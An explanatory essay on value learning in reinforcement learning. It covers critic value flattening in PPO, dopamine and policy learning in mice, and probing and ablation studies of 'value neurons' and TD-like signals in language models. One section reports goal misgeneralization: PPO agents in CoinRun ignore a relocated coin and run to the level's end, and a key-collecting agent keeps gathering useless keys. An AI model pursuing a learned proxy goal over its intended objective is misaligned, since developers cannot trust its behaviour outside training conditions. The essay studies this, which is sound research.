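Even when developers train a critic, it may not track how the chance of success changes during an answer. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, stopped a language model partway through its answers, had it continue many times from each point and recorded how often it succeeded. They found that the success rate sometimes changed sharply from one step to the next while the critic's prediction hardly moved, which they call value flattening.

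A critic that predicts the same value at every token would make PPO behave much like GRPO. If the critic predicts 0.5 throughout a correct answer and PPO doesn't bootstrap, every token has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The actor then learns nothing about which step mattered in that answer, even though training used a value function.

Li and colleagues suggest two causes. Every token in an answer has the same target, the final reward, so the training loss pulls the predictions within that answer together. Neighbouring states also share almost all their text, so updating one changes the others in much the same way. The shared target alone can't explain this, because Monte Carlo learning uses the same kind of target and still finds the right values when each state's value is stored separately in a table. In that setting, many episodes pass through the same state and their outcomes average out,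 whereas a language model rarely writes the same long text twice.

Their remedy is to train the critic at only three well-separated points in each answer. This reduced the critic's error by 36% when measured 30% of the way through an answer, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%, and it also improved the policies. *TPPO* (2026) instead builds a critic that adds up changes in value along the answer, and *Bringing Value Models Back* proposes one that reasons in words before it gives a number.

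Qi and colleagues also found that an ordinary critic predicted values outside the possible range. The reward in their test was always 0 or 1, but some predictions fell outside those limits, and training became unstable. They restricted predictions to the range 0 to 1 and made several other changes to the usual method. With only one answer per question and the same total number of answers, their version matched or exceeded a group method that used 16 answers per question.

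### When the actor and critic disagree

Even if the critic learns clear values, the policy may pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes PPO agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

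The critic had also failed to learn that the coin mattered. Langosco and colleagues compared its predictions for 950 images of the game, with and without a coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no noticeable difference.

The researchers then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. Instead, the agent kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic's values depended on the agent being near the wall, but the actor had learned to move right.

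The actor and critic could differ like this because the coin ended each training episode, so the agent never had to decide what to do beyond the wall. Moving right had a positive advantage on the way to the coin, and the policy could learn this without learning where the reward was. Someone who examined only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. But the disagreement arose in an altered game, so it doesn't show that actors and critics often disagree in the conditions they trained in.

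Another of their experiments bears more directly on means and ends. The agent collected keys, each of which could open one chest, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen and never opened the remaining chests.

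Unlike the agent on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*, this agent had a correct reward function. It still pursued a means beyond the point where it was useful, which delayed its reward. But it wasn't learning during the test, so we can't tell from the experiment whether further training would have removed the habit. A policy that simply heads for visible keys would behave the same way without assigning them any value.

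### Do mice learn a policy directly?

The theory that dopamine signals the TD error assumes that animals learn values. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) argue that mice can also learn a policy directly. Thirsty mice heard a tone and, a second after it ended, received a drop of sweetened water whatever they did. Over hundreds of trials, they learned to lick in advance and to react faster, so they collected the water sooner.

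The researchers fitted two simple models with the same number of adjustable parameters to the behaviour of nine mice. One learned values, and the other adjusted a policy with a method like REINFORCE. The policy model fitted significantly better. In a more detailed version, dopamine set how much the mouse learned from each trial, and a separate signal determined the direction of the change.

Two findings support this role for dopamine. Mice with larger early dopamine responses to the water licked less before it arrived, hundreds of trials later, and took longer to collect it. If a dopamine burst were the error that drives learning, these mice should have learned more.

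The researchers also roughly doubled the dopamine response to the water on selected trials. In five mice, they did this only when the mouse had licked in advance. These mice licked less, though they should have licked more if dopamine reinforces whatever the animal has just done. Six other mice received the boost only when they hadn't licked in advance, and they licked more.

The policy model predicts both results. Once a mouse is good at the task, it has little room to improve, so trials with early licking tend to go slightly worse than expected. Learning more from those trials weakens the habit. Trials without early licking tend to go better than expected, so learning more from them has the opposite effect.

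Value learning may still occur alongside this. When Coddington and colleagues used bursts about five times as strong as the natural response, a light shown before them came to trigger dopamine on its own, as a value model predicts. Bursts of natural strength didn't have this effect. The team suggests that many earlier experiments used unnaturally strong stimulation and so produced learning that resembled value learning. That suggestion doesn't fully agree with the results of Sharpe and colleagues, whose one-second bursts gave a cue no measurable value, but the two teams measured value in different ways.

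The evidence comes from one simple task and small groups of mice. The policy model also still needs a baseline, because it compares how quickly the mouse collects the water with a measure of expected performance. That measure comes from the policy network's own output, so the model needs no separate value function.

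## Do policies trained or run without a critic carry a value signal inside?

A policy's choices reveal only part of what its network computes. A language model that writes a proof word by word might also compute how likely the proof is to succeed. Researchers use probing to test whether the network contains such a signal and intervention to test whether the network uses it.

Both methods work on activations, the numbers that each layer of a network computes from its input. To probe a layer, a researcher records its activations in many states and trains a small model, the probe, to predict some quantity from them. If the probe predicts well in new states, the activations contain enough information to estimate that quantity. In an intervention, the researcher changes some activations while the network runs, often by setting them to zero, and observes how the network's behaviour changes.

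### How both methods can mislead

Suppose a policy network for the corridor from S to M to G has three activations that only mark the agent's position: (1, 0, 0) at S, (0, 1, 0) at M and (0, 0, 1) at G. A probe that multiplies them by 0.81, 0.9 and 1 and adds the results gives the exact value of every state. But the network never calculated any values. The probe learned them from its own training data, as one weight for each position.

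An intervention on this network would also look like evidence of value. Setting the three activations to zero removes the agent's position from the input to the later layers, so the agent may stop reaching the food. Zeroing can also do damage just by giving those layers a combination of numbers that never came up in training.

### Predicting success from a few activations

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) looks for a value signal in language models. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of a half-written answer is the chance that the model will finish it correctly.

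They expected to find a value signal partly because a formula links a soft-optimal policy to values. They offer this only as motivation, and a policy can fit the formula without representing how good the state is.

Their probe is a two-layer network that takes the activations of one of the model's layers and outputs one number. They trained it by TD learning on the model's own answers, with a prediction at every token. This amounts to training a small critic on a finished model, so a good result doesn't show that the model already had a critic inside.

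Xu and colleagues then ranked the activations by how heavily the probe weighted them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe's predictions hardly got worse, even with less than 1% of a layer's activations left. They call the remaining activations "value neurons", by analogy with the brain, though each is one position in the list of numbers that a layer outputs.

They made most of these predictions after the model had received the question but before it started to answer. The score is the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a randomly chosen question that the model will get right than to one it will get wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four small models and two sets of questions, one in mathematics and one in science, the averages were:

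| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Probe on the value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Simpler probe on all the layer's activations | 0.60 |
| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.52 |
| Probability of the model's first token | 0.48 |

The first figure uses whichever level of pruning worked best, which favours the probe. Even so, the probe predicts only slightly better than question length, and for one of the four models question length did better on both sets. Xu and colleagues chose TD training partly to stop the probe from relying on fixed features of the question. But before the answer starts, the model has only the question, so the probe may be picking up signs that the question is hard. Predictions from the last token of a finished answer were better, mostly above 0.8.

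The signal doesn't seem to be left over from a critic. Xu and colleagues compared a base model with two versions that developers had trained further by reinforcement learning. They took the top 1% of activations in each model, then measured the overlap between the base model and each version by dividing the number of activations in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 0.28 for one version and 0.29 for the other, compared with 0.005 expected by chance. Much of the information was therefore in the same places before reinforcement learning began.

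### Removing the value neurons

To test whether the model needs these activations, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. Their 7-billion-parameter model normally solves 75.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of activations chosen in other ways. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random choice | Chosen by a next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
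|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |

(Wanda is an existing method for deciding which parts of a network to prune.)

The model clearly depends heavily on the value neurons, but the drop in its score may be too large to support the explanation that they hold a value. A model that had lost only its estimate of success might stick with a bad approach for too long, but it should still solve some easy problems, as an actor does after its developers delete the critic. This model scored 1.2%, so zeroing these activations in layer 5 probably broke something more basic.

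The next-token probe is also a weaker control than it looks. Xu and colleagues trained it in the same way to predict the next token instead of the reward, and zeroing the activations it ranked highest did no harm. Yet the model must work out the next token to write anything. So an activation can be useful to a probe without being important to the network, and we can't tell from the ranking alone what the value neurons do.

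Xu and colleagues also checked whether the damage was specific to reasoning by zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 and testing the model on five sets of questions.

| Questions | Type | Normal score | Value neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
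| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

They take this as a sign that the neurons are specifically related to reward. But a model can also succeed or fail at a factual question, so a general value signal should be present there too. Answer length could also explain the result. If the damage ruined one step in every hundred, a one-step answer would survive 99% of the time, but a 70-step solution only about half the time. The comparison also covers only layer 2, where zeroing the value neurons did the least harm on MATH500.

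Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary and name two problems. A probe trained on a different sample of answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons may also overlap with unusually large activations, which networks often depend on for reasons unrelated to reward. When they instead zeroed four known kinds of unusually important activations or weights in layer 2, the lowest MATH500 score was 65.8%, compared with 37.0% for the value neurons. That makes the second problem less likely there, but they don't report the same check for layer 5. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, but don't give its results in that passage.

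### Signals that resemble TD errors

A model that tracks its chance of success might also register changes in that chance. Xu and colleagues divided answers into paragraphs and had the model continue several times from the end of each one. They used the change in its success rate from one paragraph to the next as each paragraph's TD error, then trained a second probe to predict that error from the activations.

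Xu and colleagues used only paragraphs that changed the success rate by more than 0.3. The rank correlation between predicted and actual TD errors averaged 0.28 across the layers of one model. When they included changes as small as 0.1, the average fell to 0.15. Again, a small share of the activations was enough, and they call these "dopamine neurons". In their examples, one of these neurons peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when the model makes a mistake.

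The signal is weak but useful. When three models wrote four versions of each paragraph and the probe picked the best one, they solved an average of 72.3% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 66.1% when the pick was random. The activations therefore contain information about whether a step helped, but this experiment doesn't test whether the models use it without the probe.

In another test, the team zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers, and the peaks and dips of one dopamine neuron moved. Zeroing a random 20% had little effect. This suggests that value neurons and dopamine neurons are linked, although any damage that disrupts the model's reasoning might also move the peaks.

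### Learning inside the prompt

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2024) found TD-like signals in Llama 3 70B as it learned about rewards from its prompt. The model played a simple text game in which it chose left or right, arrived at an apple or an orange, chose again and received points. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could improve only by using the record of earlier rounds in the prompt. It did improve, and Q-learning described its choices better than a model that considered only the next reward.

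Each layer of Llama outputs 8,192 numbers per token, and a single number can help represent several unrelated concepts. Demircan and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared these features with the TD errors of a Q-learning agent, and the best match had a correlation of 0.58.

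Switching off this one feature made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learner, whereas switching off the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer did not make it less like a Q-learner. This is more precise than zeroing 1% of a layer, but the control is weak because a feature unrelated to TD errors may have little to do with the game. The correlation of 0.58 is also the highest from a search through many features in 80 layers, so it probably overstates the true correlation.

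In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a grid. It predicted the same moves less accurately when the prompt showed random rewards, so it was using the rewards and not just copying a pattern. Switching off four features that matched the TD error made its predictions much worse, while switching off control features made little difference.

The third task had no rewards. Llama predicted the next place on a random walk through a network of 15 connected places, given the list of places already visited. Its features matched the successor matrix, which records expected future visits, better than they matched a table of single steps (0.62 compared with 0.49). Switching off the feature that best matched the TD error for learning the successor matrix reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

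That result matters because an agent with a successor matrix can work out which places its rewards come from. But Demircan and colleagues didn't test whether Llama combines such a matrix with rewards. They studied one model, with autoencoders trained separately for each task, and they acknowledge that the match with Q-learning is imperfect.

### Testing a probe against a ceiling

The corridor example showed that a probe can compute a value from only the agent's position. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) accounts for this by first measuring how much a probe could predict from the state alone.

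They studied recurrent policies, which carry a memory from one step to the next because the agent can't see everything that matters. They asked whether this memory holds the value gradient, which is how much the value would change if the state shifted slightly in each direction. Like a policy's action probabilities, the gradient shows which way to go but not how good the current state is.

In the main test, the agent had to bring a simulated system with two variables to rest while observing only one of them. Leeftink and colleagues calculated the true value gradients along 500 optimal paths and trained a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, to predict those gradients from each policy's memory.

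A linear probe given the true state instead of the memory explained 87.0% of the variation in the gradient. A policy that only tracks the state could therefore score about this well without representing anything more about value. Leeftink and colleagues recalculated this figure for the states each policy visited and looked for policies that exceeded it.

| Type of memory | Explained, trained on reward alone | Compared with ceiling | Explained, with added training | Compared with ceiling |
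|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 72.7% | −14.0 | 93.2% | +6.6 |
| GRU | 87.0% | +0.3 | 95.0% | +8.8 |
| minGRU | 88.5% | +2.4 | 91.5% | +5.5 |
| minLSTM | 86.4% | +0.3 | 92.0% | +6.0 |
| LRU | 86.5% | +0.8 | 86.7% | +3.3 |
| S6 | 90.9% | +4.9 | 92.0% | +6.0 |

With ordinary training, only S6 was clearly above the ceiling. Without the ceiling to compare against, the GRU's 87% would have looked like good evidence of a value gradient.

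The added training pushed each policy's memory to match the gradient of its critic. Afterwards, every type except LRU was clearly above the ceiling. Policies trained this way also earned more reward in two tasks with simulated humanoid robots, although S6 gained little. These policies would keep some of the critic's information even if developers deleted the critic.

All of these policies were trained with PPO and a critic, so the experiment doesn't test training without one. Beating the ceiling also doesn't prove that the policy represents value. In this task, the best action is proportional to one component of the value gradient, and the network computes its action as a weighted sum of its memory. A policy that acts well must therefore make that component easy for a linear probe to find, even if it represents nothing else about value.

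No similar ceiling exists for Xu and colleagues' probe, though question length gives a rough idea of how much a very simple cue can predict. A stricter comparison would train the same probe on a description of the question from a separate model that does not answer it.

### Information that the reward ignores

A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to predict sequences that depended on two hidden variables. They then trained the models further with a reward that depended on only one of the variables, to see what happened to the information about the other.

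This resembles the problem of food and water, where the reward does not depend on a difference that a model may need for predicting what comes next.

Li and colleagues used a probe to test whether the model still represented the ignored variable. They then swapped two histories that differed only in that variable to see whether the model's decision changed. They also measured how much of the variation in the activations the variable accounted for. They call information erased if it is gone, rerouted if it remains but no longer affects decisions, and rescaled if it still affects decisions but accounts for less of the variation.

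In one comparison, a model learned to imitate examples whose authors had ignored the second variable. The part of the information that helps predict the next token remained 98% as easy to recover as before, but the model's decisions were only 15% as sensitive to the variable. A model trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, reached the same reward and kept its full sensitivity.

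The penalty has this effect because the best policy under it changes the original model's odds between two answers only if their expected rewards differ. Suppose the original model is three times as likely to give one correct answer as another in some contexts, and a third as likely in others. The trained model should keep both ratios, although doing so earns no extra reward.

Without the penalty, the small models usually settled on one answer per category regardless of context, while two larger language models exaggerated their original preferences ten- to twentyfold. In both cases, the unused information mostly remained in the network. Li and colleagues found that information was erased only after very long training with strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights, and only if neither the reward nor the next token depended on it.

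Information can also become harder to use without disappearing. Of 172 training runs in which the ignored variable's share of the variation fell below a tenth of its original level, 153 kept at least 90% of the recoverable information. But when Li and colleagues trained a new output to use the variable, the output learned more slowly as the remaining variation got smaller.

These results make it plausible that a policy trained on a combined reward still contains information about which reward is coming. They also show why finding that information with a probe wouldn't be enough. However, the small models' decisions were single steps, and the larger models' decisions were about artificial sequences, so we don't know how strong these effects are in ordinary training.

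### An experiment with two rewards

Xu and colleagues found that the value neurons for two sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions overlapped more than expected by chance. Every test rewarded correct answers, so the overlap could reflect either a general signal for reward or a signal for correctness alone. Researchers would have to train a policy on at least two types of reward to find out whether its internal value retains information about the source of reward.

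Suppose an agent moves through mazes that contain food and water, and each unit of either earns a reward of 1. The agent trains without a critic and receives only the total reward. The amounts of food and water should vary independently, so that some states have the same total value from different sources. Researchers would then train one probe on the agent's activations to predict future food and another to predict future water, and compare both with probes that receive only the layout of the maze.

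Even a probe that beat this ceiling might have found a detector for visible food rather than a value signal. The two should behave differently when the food moves. At γ = 0.9, the value of one unit of food falls from 0.81 to 0.59 if it moves from the third step ahead to the sixth, and to zero if a wall blocks the way. A detector would keep responding as long as the food was in view.

In the decisive step, the researchers would reduce the food signal in two corridors, one leading to food and the other to water. Each corridor has a value of 0.81 at the start and a side exit with an unrelated reward of 0.5.

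| What the policy contains | Food corridor | Water corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Separate food and water values | Agent takes the side exit | Agent walks on |
| One combined value | Choice changes in the same way as in the water corridor | Choice changes in the same way as in the food corridor |
| A value that the policy doesn't use | Agent walks on | Agent walks on |
| No value, and the intervention damages navigation | Agent gets lost | Agent may get lost too |

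Reducing the water signal should give the reverse pattern if the values are separate. The researchers should also check that the agent can still avoid walls and reach a marked exit, since an intervention that breaks these skills has removed more than the value signal.

Two further policies would show whether the method works. One would be trained with weights on food and water that change between episodes and appear in its input, so it would have to treat the two differently to do well. If the probes and interventions couldn't separate food from water in this policy, their failure to do so in the main policy would mean little. The other would be trained in mazes where food and water look identical and appear in the same places equally often. Nothing in its input or reward would distinguish them, so any apparent separation would come from an error in the method.

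A similar test could use a language model that earns one point for a correct answer and another for staying within a length limit. If reducing the signal for correctness only made the model less accurate, and reducing the signal for length only made it exceed the limit more often, the model would have represented the two sources separately. If reducing either signal affected both accuracy and staying within the limit in the same way, a single combined value would be the more likely explanation, provided the model could still write normally.
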